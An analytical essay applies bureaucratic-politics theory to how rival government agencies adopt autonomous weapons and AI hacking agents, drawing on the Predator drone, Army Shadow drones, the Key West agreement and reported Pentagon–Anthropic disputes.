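# How Rival Government Agencies Adopt Autonomous Offensive AI, and What Follows for Arms Control and Escalation

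## What bureaucratic politics is, and which weapons are at issue

Bureaucratic politics is the view that government decisions result from bargaining among officials and organisations with different interests. American scholars developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly by studying Cold War cases, in response to accounts that treated a country as a single decision-maker. It is relevant to autonomous weapons and to AI that breaks into computer networks because armed services, intelligence agencies, ministries and political offices compete over who gets these tools, who approves their use and who answers for the results.

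In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, and to make its own suppliers do the same. Top officials called the company a "supply chain risk". Two months later, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the department's electronic eavesdropping agency, was using Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos Preview. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). If the story is right, the department was using Anthropic's products while its lawyers told a court that those products threatened national security. This is easier to explain by asking what particular officials wanted from Anthropic than by asking what the United States wanted. Some in the Defense Department thought the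 company's conduct in contract talks had proved it unreliable, while others in the administration wanted to end the dispute so that they could use its tools.

### The weapons

Autonomous offensive AI consists of autonomous weapon systems and AI hacking agents. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. For example, a soldier might choose when to launch a drone and which stretch of road to send it to, and the drone's software would then pick out a lorry there and steer the drone into it. An AI hacking agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps of a computer intrusion with little or no human direction, such as finding a flaw in a server, writing code to exploit it and moving on to the next machine. Fielding a system means giving it to units for operational use, as distinct from developing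 or testing it.

AI that only advises on targets falls outside these definitions. Such software sorts drone footage or ranks possible targets, and an officer decides whether to fire. Armed forces use AI for a good deal of this advisory work. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, list intelligence, data analysis and planning support alongside movement and targeting on the battlefield.

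None of these lines is very firm. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons. This is partly because autonomy is often a setting. Many drones and other weapons already have fully automated engagement modes, as Jon Lindsay pointed out in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), so the same launcher may count as autonomous in one mode and not in another. The line between advising and selecting is no firmer. An officer who approved eighty recommended targets in an hour, with forty-five seconds for each, would formally have selected every one, though in practice the system may have made the choice.

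The difficulty with hacking is that defenders and attackers need the same skill. Axios reported that most organisations with access to Mythos used it to scan their own systems for exploitable flaws. Anthropic had nevertheless limited access to about 40 organisations because it judged the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for wider release. The reporters could not establish how the NSA was using it. A model like this becomes a hacking agent when somebody connects it to the right tools and directs it at somebody else's network, and outsiders can see very little of that.

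Officials care how a system is labelled because the label can determine which review it must pass, so a programme office in a hurry will prefer "decision aid" to "autonomous weapon". Anthropic had asked for a contract that excluded the development of autonomous weapons, while the department wanted the model for "all lawful purposes". The exclusion Anthropic wanted would apply only to systems that the definition of "autonomous weapon" covers.

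### Three ways to explain one drone

The political scientist Graham Allison developed the standard version of the theory by studying the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) compares foreign policy to a chess game that an observer can follow only on a screen. The observer will assume that one player is moving the pieces to win. After several games, though, the moves might suggest a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or several players with different aims who share the pieces and bargain over every move. Allison turned these three possibilities into models, now usually called the rational actor, organisational process (here, organisational routine) and governmental politics models.

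An invented case shows how they differ. Suppose a government announces that it will field an attack drone that can find and strike armoured vehicles by itself, six months after a neighbouring rival paraded something similar. The army asked for 2,000 drones but gets 600, which go to its artillery regiments. Each has a radio link that lets an operator call off the strike, even though the drone's purpose is to work where the enemy jams such links.

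An analyst using the rational actor model treats the state as a single person pursuing a goal. On this account, the parade created a problem, the government weighed its options, and 600 drones were enough to restore the balance at a tolerable price. The radio link lowers the risk of a massacre where there is no jamming. This explanation is simple and accounts for the timing well. Its weakness is that the analyst works backwards from the act to a goal that would make it sensible, and with some ingenuity can find such a goal for almost any detail.

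In the organisational routine model, governments act through large organisations that follow established procedures, and the best prediction of what they will do tomorrow is what they are doing today. An analyst using this model would look at what the artillery was doing last year. Perhaps the regiments already had a remotely piloted drone, with launch trucks, a training course and a budget line, and the new drone is the old one with different software. In that case, the radio link was carried over from the old drone without anyone deciding on it, and the order for 600 is last year's plus a little.

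Under the governmental politics model, the analyst asks who took part in the decision. The army chief wanted 2,000 drones. The air force chief wanted none outside air force command, because money for drones might come out of the budget for piloted aircraft. The foreign minister, in the middle of treaty talks, would not agree without some form of human veto, and the finance minister cut the order. The government ended up with a drone that no one had proposed. Allison insisted that officials' combined actions often produce a result none of them intended.

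The explanations can all be partly true of the same drone, but depending on which one they were testing, an investigator would look at intelligence on the rival, the artillery's old manuals, or the meeting minutes and recollections of the people who bargained.

### Essence, channels and seats

The usual explanation for why an air force chief would care who owns a drone is organisational essence, an idea from Morton Halperin, the theory's other main author. It means the mission that the dominant group in an agency regards as its core purpose. For the US Air Force of the 1960s, that was flying. Promotion depended on years of distinguished service to that mission, and pilots spent their days with other pilots, thinking about enemy aircraft and their own. Allison thought this made the service's constant search for new manned bombers predictable. He also noticed that agencies defend their share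 of the budget as well as the amount they receive. President Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4 per cent more dollars but a smaller percentage of defence spending, and the service's outburst puzzled civilians who had looked only at the dollars.

Officials bargain through action channels, the established procedures for making particular kinds of government decisions, which determine who has a say. Allison, who at first called them circuits, gave the example of weapons purchases, which officials settle in the annual budget round, whereas a crisis goes to the White House and a handful of departments. Autonomous offensive AI does not always have an obvious channel. An AI hacking agent could be handled as a weapons purchase, a software subscription or an intelligence operation. Different people would have a say in each case, so a dispute over how to classify the agent may really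 be about who gets to decide.

Allison popularized the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit. He illustrated it with the late 1940s dispute over the B-36 bomber. Admiral Radford testified that the aircraft was a bad gamble with national security. The Air Force secretary, Stuart Symington, said that it could fly from America with an atomic bomb and destroy targets that ground armies might need years to reach. Both were patriots, and each took the position his job would predict. Allison considered the saying highly reliable for budgets and procurement, but on other issues he gave considerable weight to personality and to the commitments people bring with them.

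Halperin's central warning in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* is that a decision that looks like an orchestrated attempt to influence a foreign government may be a shaky compromise between rival parts of the government that made it. This makes other countries' behaviour harder to interpret.

### The objections

The best-known attack on the theory came quickly. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner 1972) argued that it hides the power of the president. Presidents appoint the heads of agencies and tend to choose people who share their outlook. They shape the action channels, the most important of which is direct access to the president. They can also move a task to another agency or create a new one. If agencies seem to run their own policies, Krasner thought, the president has not been paying attention, and what presidents attend to reflects what they value. He also objected on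 moral grounds that if the bureaucracy was responsible for the Vietnam War, voters have nobody to punish.

Krasner also pointed out that officials often do not take the positions their posts would predict. In 1966 and 1967, the defense secretary pressed for diplomacy in Vietnam while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives. Later work partly supports this point. *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* (Hoyt 2000), a review of the debate, cites several tests that found no link between officials' posts and their positions.

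Allison's defenders have a fair reply on presidential power, partly because Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing on how governments carry out policy than on how they choose it. Even a president who spent nearly all his time on one naval blockade could not fully control it. Fielding a weapon mostly means carrying out policy by writing the manual, setting the software's limits and deciding which unit trains first, and no president will follow all that for long. The defence is weaker on the link between officials' posts and their positions. Allison and his later co-author Philip Zelikow retreated in 1999 to saying that a post "strongly influenced" a stance, which is plausible and hard to test.

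In a 1973 critique, which Hoyt summarises, Robert Art objected that if officials may act on national, organisational, domestic political and personal interests, nobody can say in advance when the organisational interest will win. The best answer is probably to apply the theory mainly to money and procurement, where Allison claimed most for it, and to expect less of it when officials argue about whether to strike.

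In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) criticised the logic of Allison's models. They classified models of policymaking by whether there is one decision maker or many, whether the many share goals, whether decision makers are fully rational, and whether they have complete information. Allison's organisational routine and governmental politics models can both describe many imperfectly rational actors with conflicting goals and incomplete information, so it is unclear what separates the two. Bendor and Hammond found the governmental politics model too complex to yield many testable predictions. They thought the rational actor model was much too simple, since Allison mostly wrote as if the state had all the information it needed.

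No one seems to have fully answered this. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the 1999 edition of Allison's book left some of the conceptual problems unresolved. Hoyt proposed limiting the theory to cases in which a group makes the decision, no single member can settle it alone, and the members disagree. By that standard the missile crisis was a poor choice of case, because Kennedy made the decision himself.

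### Telling a bargain from a strategy

The objections matter for autonomous weapons because a threat from a rival and the interest of an agency so often favor the same decision. An air force that wants a drone will cite the enemy's drone, and the enemy may really have one. Evidence that an agency wanted the weapon, or that a rival was building it, therefore does little to distinguish the two explanations. The useful evidence comes from cases where they predict different outcomes.

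| What to look at | If the state is responding to a rival | If agencies are bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Orders follow changes in what the rival can do | Orders follow budget rounds, new appointments or lost turf fights |
| Who argues for what | Officials who see the same intelligence tend to agree, whoever employs them | Positions follow who would own the weapon or lose money to it |
| Design and numbers | Features suit the military problem | Some features suit no military purpose but settle a quarrel |
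| Contradictory acts | They end soon after somebody senior notices | They persist, because each has a sponsor |
| A clear order from the top | Agencies comply | Agencies delay, reinterpret or quietly carry on |

Hoyt's three conditions come first, because the right-hand column does not help explain a decision that one leader plainly made. The last row is the most informative because it addresses Krasner's argument on its own terms. Timing is the weakest evidence, since a government responding to a rival also has to wait for its budget round.

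The table omits duplicate programmes because they are not clear evidence of rivalry. A government unsure which design will work might sensibly pay two agencies to build much the same hacking tool. This follows from Bendor and Hammond's criticism of the assumption of complete information, which implies that bureaucratic politics should be tested against a model of a rational but uncertain state. They also stress that people who share a goal can fail to coordinate, so poor coordination alone does not show a conflict of interest.

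Johansen and Kruck recently traced how the US government has tried to control the private companies that develop autonomous weapons technology. Over the decades, the government moved from building capacity together with firms to light regulation, then to trying to build capacity inside the state, and then to hard regulation. Johansen and Kruck concluded that the pace of technological change and the strength of geopolitical competition explain these shifts better than domestic politics does. This counts against using bureaucratic politics to explain the broad direction of policy, but it leaves open which agency ends up with the weapons and on what terms.

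Evidence of bargaining is also hard to get. Allison warned that documents tend to conceal it, and that each participant knows a small piece of the story and remembers it badly. Much of the record for 2025 and 2026 consists of unnamed officials talking to reporters, and officials who leak usually have a side. The NSA's use of Mythos illustrates the difficulty. The government took contradictory actions at the same time and officials were openly split, which fits bargaining. But a unified government might also blacklist a supplier to force better terms while keeping its best product, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was negotiating for access to Mythos during the ban. These facts alone don't settle which explanation is right.

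### What early work on military AI expected

Andrew Imbrie, a former State Department policy planner, applied the theory to military AI in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019). Imbrie expected agencies to have less influence in a crisis, when people defer to the president, and less influence over the use of force than over how scarce money is divided. They would have more influence while officials were drafting and carrying out policy, and where career staff made the decisions instead of political appointees. AI in 2019 seemed to meet the conditions for strong bureaucratic influence, because there was no crisis, governments had announced their strategies and were filling in the details, and most leaders understood little about the technology.

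The forecast was for turf battles and slow adoption. Imbrie's warning example, borrowed from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, was the X-47B, a drone that the US Navy declined to turn into a regular programme. A machine that manages a battle threatens many careers, while one that reviews surveillance footage threatens few. The Pentagon requested less than $1 billion for AI in its 2020 budget, and it took more than seven years on average to turn a concept into a first working capability. CSET's *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom*, from January 2020, also argued that success in adopting military technology depends more on organisational change and bureaucratic politics than on invention. As late as 2023, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argued that war "at machine speed" was ten years away and always would be, because AI needs plentiful data and stable rules, and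 war provides neither.

Some of this is now out of date. By April 2026 officials were competing for access to Mythos, a commercial model that its maker, Anthropic, thought too dangerous to release widely. Leaders were paying attention too, and the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary met Anthropic's chief executive in person to discuss the model. Imbrie had worried mainly about how to draw private firms in, but Anthropic was now part of the bargaining and set its own conditions on what the government might do with its product. Lindsay's argument has held up better in one respect. It led him to expect military AI mostly in orderly, rule-bound settings, and a signals-intelligence agency is closer to that than a battlefield is.

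Imbrie's distinction between the use of force and the division of money needs rethinking for weapons that select their own targets. A commander using an ordinary weapon decides at the time whom to attack, but for an autonomous weapon, part of that decision is made months or years earlier by the people who write its requirements, choose its training data and set limits on what it may engage. They do this in procurement offices and at test ranges, where presidents seldom look and agencies have most of their influence.

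## Why some agencies want autonomous weapons and others resist them

Bureaucracies exist to perform set tasks the same way every time, and the political scientist Stephen Rosen, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation*, thought that military ones have trouble changing because "they are designed not to change." The US Army's experience with the RQ-7 Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, suggests that attitudes to a technology also differ between parts of the same force. Infantry brigades used the Shadow for years to watch the ground around them. From 2014 the Army paired it with Apache attack helicopters in its aviation units. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator who saw the transfer, recalls that the infantry regarded the drone as a "valued asset"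 and the aviators as "just a liability".

The aircraft was the same in both places, but the aviators needed something different from it. Some of their complaints were fair, since it took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. An agency may reject a weapon to protect itself or because the weapon works poorly.

### How an agency reaches a position

Agencies tend to judge a weapon by what it does for their organisational essence, or core mission. In Army aviation, the dominant group flies helicopters. When the branch took over the Shadow drone, it used the drone to find targets for Apaches that stayed behind cover, and an officer in the first squadron to deploy this way spoke of giving drone operators a "gun pilot mentality". Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, complains that nobody thought of changing the gun pilots' mentality instead.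 Pilots can accept a drone that makes them better at flying and shooting, but they are much less willing to have one that does the job without them, even if it is the better weapon.

Budgets also affect whether agencies want autonomous weapons. In 2016, when budgets were tight, Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, dismissed the idea of buying more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." He was probably right that more drones would have left less money for manned aircraft, and the people who depend on an old weapon already have a say when somebody proposes a new one. Officials can be much keener on a weapon when another agency pays for it, and arguments over cost-sharing can hold up a programme that everyone says they want.

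Promotion also affects which weapons an agency wants, but more slowly. Rosen wrote that power in the military comes from control over who rises to senior command, and *Promoting Counterinsurgents* (Abu Muqawama, 2007) applied this to the choice of American generals. The US Army's drone operators are enlisted soldiers, who earn less than helicopter pilots and still do the menial chores that go with their rank. If a weapon's specialists never become generals, it has to rely on generals from other specialties to argue for its funding. Promotion and praise can also keep a poor weapon in use. The Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to flying with Shadow drones, while some units on combat deployments left theirs behind.

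Officials also consider who will take the blame. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, a warship captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The captain would have had to answer for the ship if the update failed. Autonomous weapons complicate responsibility because the person who answers for a strike may not have chosen the target, so everyone involved has a reason to want someone else to sign the approval.

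These considerations often conflict, and offices inside one agency weigh them differently. The counterterrorism staff of an intelligence agency might want an armed drone because it would help them do their job, while the director, who would have to explain a botched strike to Congress, might not. An agency's position may just be the view of whichever side won the internal dispute.

### Who makes armed forces change

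This account makes large changes look unlikely, but armed forces do sometimes make them. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, follows an earlier survey by Adam Grissom in dividing the explanations into four schools, based on civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture. The two best-known books differ on whether outsiders can force the change.

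Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) finds the balance of power more useful than organisation theory for explaining the French army's defensive doctrine, the British air defence system and the German Blitzkrieg between the world wars. In Posen's account, political leaders who fear a rival state intervene and push the military to change, with help from mavericks, officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with civilians. This implies that adoption of autonomous weapons should jump when leaders are frightened, and that an armed service left alone in a quiet decade should do little.

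Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) draws mostly on American cases and gives civilians much less credit. Rosen found innovation easier in peacetime than in war, no harder when money was short, and not closely tied to intelligence about the enemy. He argued that change comes when senior officers win an argument inside their own service about how it will win the next war, then create a route to high rank for younger officers who practise the new method. His model case is Rear Admiral Moffett, the first chief of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. Aviators at first objected to him as a battleship officer, but he won the political fight they needed won. Even so, the Navy took 24 years to get from its first formal look at aviation in 1919 to a settled carrier doctrine in 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014).

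On Rosen's view, an observer should watch promotion lists more closely than ministers' speeches. The signs in the US Army are mixed. It has created career paths in AI and robotics, but Steckler expects the entry requirements for AI officers to produce too few of them, and the Army will not assign robotics technicians below the brigade level. Autonomous weapons also present a difficulty that Moffett did not face with carrier aviation, which produced admirals who were pilots. It is less clear whose careers autonomous weapons would advance, since much of their appeal is that they need fewer people.

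The third account is the adoption-capacity theory of Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. It holds that the speed of adoption depends on how much money a technology requires and how far an organisation must change to use it at scale. Civilians and generals matter less in this account than those two demands. An uncrewed wingman for a fighter jet is expensive, but a fighter squadron can adopt it with little reorganisation. Small drones cost little each, but a force that uses hundreds of thousands of them has to rewrite its doctrine and overhaul its training and supply system. One would therefore expect rich, well-established armed forces to adopt the wingman first.

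Steckler expects much the same pattern, but because large aircraft can carry the sensors and computers that autonomy needs and small ones can't. So if the United States ends up with a few large autonomous aircraft and masses of small piloted ones, that will not show whether Horowitz is right. Ukraine fits none of the three accounts well. Its leaders at first resisted first-person-view drones, the small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, partly because they seemed low-tech. Demand from the front line overrode them. Griffin notes that scholars mostly studied change led from the top and have had to add this kind of change from below.

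### Who would pay for the Predator, and who would fire it

The arming of the Predator drone is a good case for comparing Posen and Rosen, because White House officials pushed for it from outside the military while a general pushed from inside. The 9/11 Commission's report gives the fullest account. By early 2000 US Navy ships could launch missiles into Afghanistan, but the government never had good enough information on Osama bin Laden's whereabouts to use them. Brigadier General Scott Gration of the Joint Staff looked for ways the US could observe bin Laden directly. The ideas included a long-range telescope on a mountain and the Predator, which was then an unarmed Air Force drone that sent back video.

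Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, brought in Charles Allen of the CIA to work on the Predator drone with the Joint Staff. The CIA and the Defense Department argued about who should pay until the White House imposed a split and the CIA agreed to fund a 60-day trial. The equipment was ready by mid-July, but legal review delayed the first flight over Afghanistan until September 7. Officials rated ten of the fifteen trial missions successful. The drone's camera twice showed a tall man in a white robe at bin Laden's compound outside Kandahar, and after the second sighting analysts decided he was probably bin Laden. The Predator was unarmed, and according to Whittle, the authorities could not organise a strike in time.

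The Air Force was soon working on a Predator that could carry a Hellfire missile. In the spring of 2001 Clarke wanted to resume the unarmed flights in the meantime. Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, argued for waiting, because the Taliban had spotted a Predator the previous autumn and sent up fighters. Black feared that the programme would end if the Taliban paraded "a charred Predator in front of CNN". Officers on the Joint Staff agreed, and the White House held off. Clarke, Black and Allen disagreed about timing, but they were a faction, a group of officials within or across agencies that pushes a shared aim against other officials. All three wanted the armed drone and tended to play down objections to it.

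Those objections came mainly from the top of the CIA. The CIA might be able to borrow a Predator, which cost about $3 million, from the Air Force. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, said the CIA should pay if it crashed, and the CIA disagreed. George Tenet, the CIA's director, also doubted that an intelligence chief should be running an armed aircraft. He wanted to know what the chain of command was, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military command. Allen recalled telling colleagues that he and the CIA's executive director would both be happy to pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled, and told them that they had no authority to do it and neither did he.

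On July 11 Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, tried to settle the dispute by telling the CIA and the Pentagon to agree on costs by August 1 and to deploy Predators capable of carrying weapons by September 1. Condoleezza Rice, Hadley's superior, told the Commission that this failed and that she had to step in. When the agencies' deputies met on August 1, they concluded that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with a Predator as an act of self-defence. They left their bosses to decide who would pay, who would authorise a strike and who would fire, and the Defense Department's representatives took no position on any of these questions. John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, returned a memo on which he had written by hand, asking whether it made sense to spend the money before anyone had decided to fly the aircraft. Clarke was furious and asked Rice to make the CIA "cease these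 bi-polar mood swings".

The heads of the agencies discussed the armed Predator drone on September 4. Wolfowitz preferred to go after bin Laden as part of a larger air strike. General Richard Myers, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, valued the drone mostly for surveillance that might enable broader strikes. The State Department was in favour, and the Treasury secretary was nervous about trying to kill an individual. They also discussed whether the CIA or the military should have the authority to fire. Rice said in summary that the government needed the armed Predator but that it was not ready, and that the CIA should consider flying it for reconnaissance only. Tenet agreed to that after talking to his staff.

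A week later al Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. By Whittle's account, armed Predators were in Uzbekistan within three days.

The Commission decided that the quarrelling had "little impact" on the weapon's progress in either direction. Engineers and General John Jumper ran the work on the drone. Jumper had seen Predators used in the Balkans, started the armed programme, and took direct charge of it after returning in 2000 to lead Air Combat Command. The Hellfire missile was a problem because its makers had built it to hit tanks, and the version planned until mid-2001 could not hit a moving vehicle. Jumper still thought the pace was remarkable, and said he "would be shocked if you found anything that went faster than this."

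The building of the weapon fits Rosen's account better than Posen's, because a senior officer, Jumper, drove the work and the White House's one attempt to dictate a timetable failed. But it happened faster than Rosen would predict, since Jumper did not have to wait for a generation of drone officers to rise through the ranks. Outsiders had more influence on whether and how the drone would be used. The White House forced the agencies to share the cost in 2000 and kept pressing for a decision in 2001, but a week before the September 11 attacks nobody had settled who would fire. Even if the engineers had finished in July, the drone might well have gone unused while the agencies argued.

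Fear of blame explains the CIA's caution better than its core mission does. Tenet told the 9/11 Commission, "I am not a policymaker." According to the Commission's *Staff Statement 7*, he and the head of the agency's operations directorate cited the lessons of Iran-Contra, the 1980s scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and aid to Nicaraguan rebels. They had concluded that the CIA should stay well behind the line between making policy and carrying it out.

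### What the services believed

The Air Force's adoption of the Predator is odd, because pilots dominate the service and the Predator has no pilot on board. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald (2025) try to explain why remotely piloted aircraft replaced munitions as the dominant part of the American unmanned arsenal. They say in their podcast that they want to counter the myth that technology advances independently of human choices. Using documents and interviews with officials such as Bill Perry, a former defense secretary, they trace unmanned weapons from land mines and torpedoes through ballistic and cruise missiles to the Predator and its successor, the Reaper. Their subject is wider than autonomy. A sea mine comes closer to the definition of an autonomous weapon system than a Predator does, because a Predator's crew fires its missiles.

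Research on the US military's adoption of autonomous weapons found that two beliefs mattered most. One was that technology advances in revolutions and that whoever moves first wins. Its leading promoter was Andrew Marshall, the long-time head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which translated Soviet research on automation in the 1980s. Marshall also cultivated junior officers and civilians who later rose to senior posts. The other belief, which spread after Vietnam, was that the American public would not tolerate casualties, so machines should replace soldiers where they could. These beliefs shaped budgets only when they had influential supporters and a shock, such as the September 11 attacks, gave those supporters an opening.

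Each service then interpreted the ideas according to its own identity. Rhodes, who reviewed the book for the Australian Army, concluded from it that service culture was a greater barrier to unmanned systems than arguments about capability. Schneider and Macdonald think the Air Force's identity favoured drones. The service was insecure about its standing as an independent force, so it eagerly took on drone missions against terrorists, though it still preferred aircraft that could also do the traditional work of an air force. As a result, they argue, the arsenal was short of the cruise missiles, mines and other munitions that would be useful against a power like China.

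Hutto, in a review for Air University Press, found the book's causal argument ambiguous. If champions succeed only when events suit them, the wars may explain most of the outcome. Rhodes thought the book underplayed demand from commanders, who wanted the Predator's ability to stay overhead far longer than crewed aircraft. The cultural explanation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary self-interest. Hutto reads the book as saying that cultural impulse, not interest, drove the Air Force. But a service that takes a mission to keep others from getting it is behaving much as Halperin or Allison would expect.

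Coventry (2026), writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, objected that the book hardly mentions the CIA, which helped pioneer the Predator, and so does not test its thesis on the most promising case. The Commission's record allows a rough test. The CIA had no corps of pilots to protect and its counterterrorism staff were eager, as one might expect from a theory of identity. But its leaders held back because of money and the risk of having to answer for a killing, so service identity alone does not seem to explain whether an agency wants such weapons.

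### Eight barriers

Schneider and Macdonald explain choices that officials made over decades. Steckler examines what is now keeping the Pentagon from becoming the "AI-first" force it plans to be, using autonomous drones as the test case. Drawing on Army service and interviews with people in the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities, Steckler identifies eight overlapping barriers. Steckler does not sort them by motive, so the third column below is an inference from the paper's examples.

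| Barrier | An example | Do agency interests explain it? | In a total war, Steckler expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Software that detects objects does about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the lab | Hardly | Progress, though perhaps not on the hardest problems |
| Industrial capacity | US drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earths | Hardly | The worst shortages to remain |
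| Testing | The Navy's Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew in 2013 but did not get clearance for operations until 2019 | A little | Faster tests, with some minimum standard |
| Integration into units | The Shadow could not keep up with the Apache | Partly, in the choice of which unit owns the drone | Continuing difficulty |
| Oversight of force | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for clearance to fire | Partly, through fear of blame | Some delay to remain |
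| Cultural inertia | The Army kept the Apache–Shadow pairing until 2025 | Largely | Change after early setbacks |
| Bureaucratic process | The services made a new drone programme use their existing contracts | Largely | Much faster decisions |
| Political obstacles | Members of Congress defended a troubled warship to protect jobs | Largely, but the interests are mostly outside the agencies | Among the first to fall |

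The last two columns line up fairly well. Steckler expects war to most quickly remove the barriers that depend on what officials and politicians want, while shortages of parts and hard engineering problems outlast the emergency. That makes sense, since fear changes people's priorities but doesn't increase battery production in China. Still, Steckler's expectations are only a judgement about a war that has not happened. They are also in tension with Rosen's finding that innovation is easier in peacetime, although Rosen meant new ways of fighting, and much of what Steckler describes is buying equipment faster.

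Replicator, the drone programme in the table, faced both kinds of barrier. The Biden administration launched it in 2023 and promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each. Replicator had no budget line of its own, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, presented as a way to avoid new bureaucracy. Its money came through the services, so they could insist on their usual contracts, and a committee drawn from them chose the aircraft. The weak industrial base also held the programme back. Steckler does not estimate how much each cause contributed, and nobody could do so from the outside.

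A service that dislikes a weapon can use a demand for more tests as a pretext for resisting it, while one that likes the weapon can skip tests. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent, and two former directors warned of "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep some barriers to adoption, including testing, because troops will not use weapons they do not trust.

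### Do bureaucracies always resist?

The record does not show that agencies always resist unmanned weapons. The Air Force armed the Predator at a pace that surprised one of its own generals, and then took on more drone missions than its culture would suggest. The CIA's counterterrorism staff wanted the armed Predator before their director did, and the infantry liked the Shadow drone. Schneider and Macdonald trace much of the enthusiasm for unmanned weapons to an office inside the Pentagon. The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadows for too long. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars and was still publishing papers in praise of the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that the pairing would end.

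Agencies seem to resist a weapon most when it would displace the group that runs the agency, as Lundy feared drones would displace helicopters. They are more welcoming when the weapon brings a new mission or when a rival might otherwise take it. This explanation fits most of these cases, but it was easy to fit because the cases are few, nearly all American, and chosen by scholars who found them interesting.

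Most of the weapons involved were also not autonomous. Human pilots flew the Predator and the Shadow remotely, and Steckler reports that armed forces have yet to adopt fully autonomous systems at scale because humans still outperform them. Ukraine has strong reasons to want weapons that can fight without a radio link, yet it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting. A commander who turns down an autonomous weapon today may be protecting a career, but may also have seen that a good pilot does better.

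## How competition for roles and money speeds or slows fielding

When two agencies build the same weapon, the duplication tends to speed up development but slow down the choice of a single design. Suppose an army and a marine corps each develop a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself. Each team knows that a minister may cancel whichever project falls behind, so both hurry, and if one design fails the other may still work. But they also compete for the same software engineers and test ranges. Once both drones fly, somebody has to cancel one, over the protests of the officers, companies and legislators who depend on it.

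A service that fears losing a mission may start building a weapon before anyone has asked it to, which speeds fielding. But if it only wants to keep the mission from a rival, it will spend little on the weapon while insisting that nobody else may build it, which can delay fielding.

An agreement on which agency does what can end these disputes, and it helps most with weapons that clearly belong to one agency. A weapon that falls between two agencies' roles has to wait while they argue over the agreement again.

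Political leaders who lose patience with the agencies may set up a new office outside them. Such an office can produce a first version quickly because it has no older weapon to protect and usually reports to somebody powerful. But it has no regiments, bases or training schools, so it must then hand the weapon to the services, whose lack of interest was often the reason the office was created.

### Dividing the field at Key West

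In March 1948 James Forrestal, the first US secretary of defense, met the chiefs of the armed services for four days at the naval base in Key West, Florida, to settle each service's role. The Air Force had been a separate service for only six months. The paper Forrestal issued in April gave each service primary functions, for which it was responsible, and collateral functions, in which it helped another service. The Air Force got strategic bombing and air support for ground troops. The Navy kept its aircraft for war at sea and could hit targets inland as part of a naval campaign, but it could not build a strategic air force of its own.

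The services soon disputed the agreement's limits. The Navy believed the agreement allowed it to build a very large aircraft carrier whose planes could deliver atomic bombs. In April 1949 Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor, cancelled the ship five days after workers laid its keel. The admirals' anger contributed to the hearings on the B-36 bomber at which Admiral Radford and the Air Force secretary contradicted each other.

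The agreement also let a service neglect a mission it owned. The Air Force was responsible for supporting ground troops but cared more about bombers and fighters, and in the 1960s the Army began developing a fast attack helicopter, the Cheyenne, to do more of this itself. By a common account, the Air Force bought the A-10, a slow and heavily armed aircraft for attacking tanks, partly to stop the Army from taking over the mission. The Army cancelled the Cheyenne, but its challenge had led the Air Force to build an aircraft it had shown little interest in while its claim to the mission was safe.

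### Two missiles for one job

The Key West paper gave little guidance on ballistic missiles. The Army could describe a missile as very long-range artillery, and the Air Force could describe the same missile as an uncrewed bomber.

In February 1955 a panel of scientists led by James Killian urged President Eisenhower to build a missile with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, enough to reach the Soviet Union from Europe or from ships. On November 8, 1955, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson approved two programmes at once, Thor for the Air Force and Jupiter for the Army and Navy jointly. The two missiles had the same range and closely related engines. Michael Armacost's *The Politics of Weapons Innovation* (1969) is the standard study of the contest that followed.

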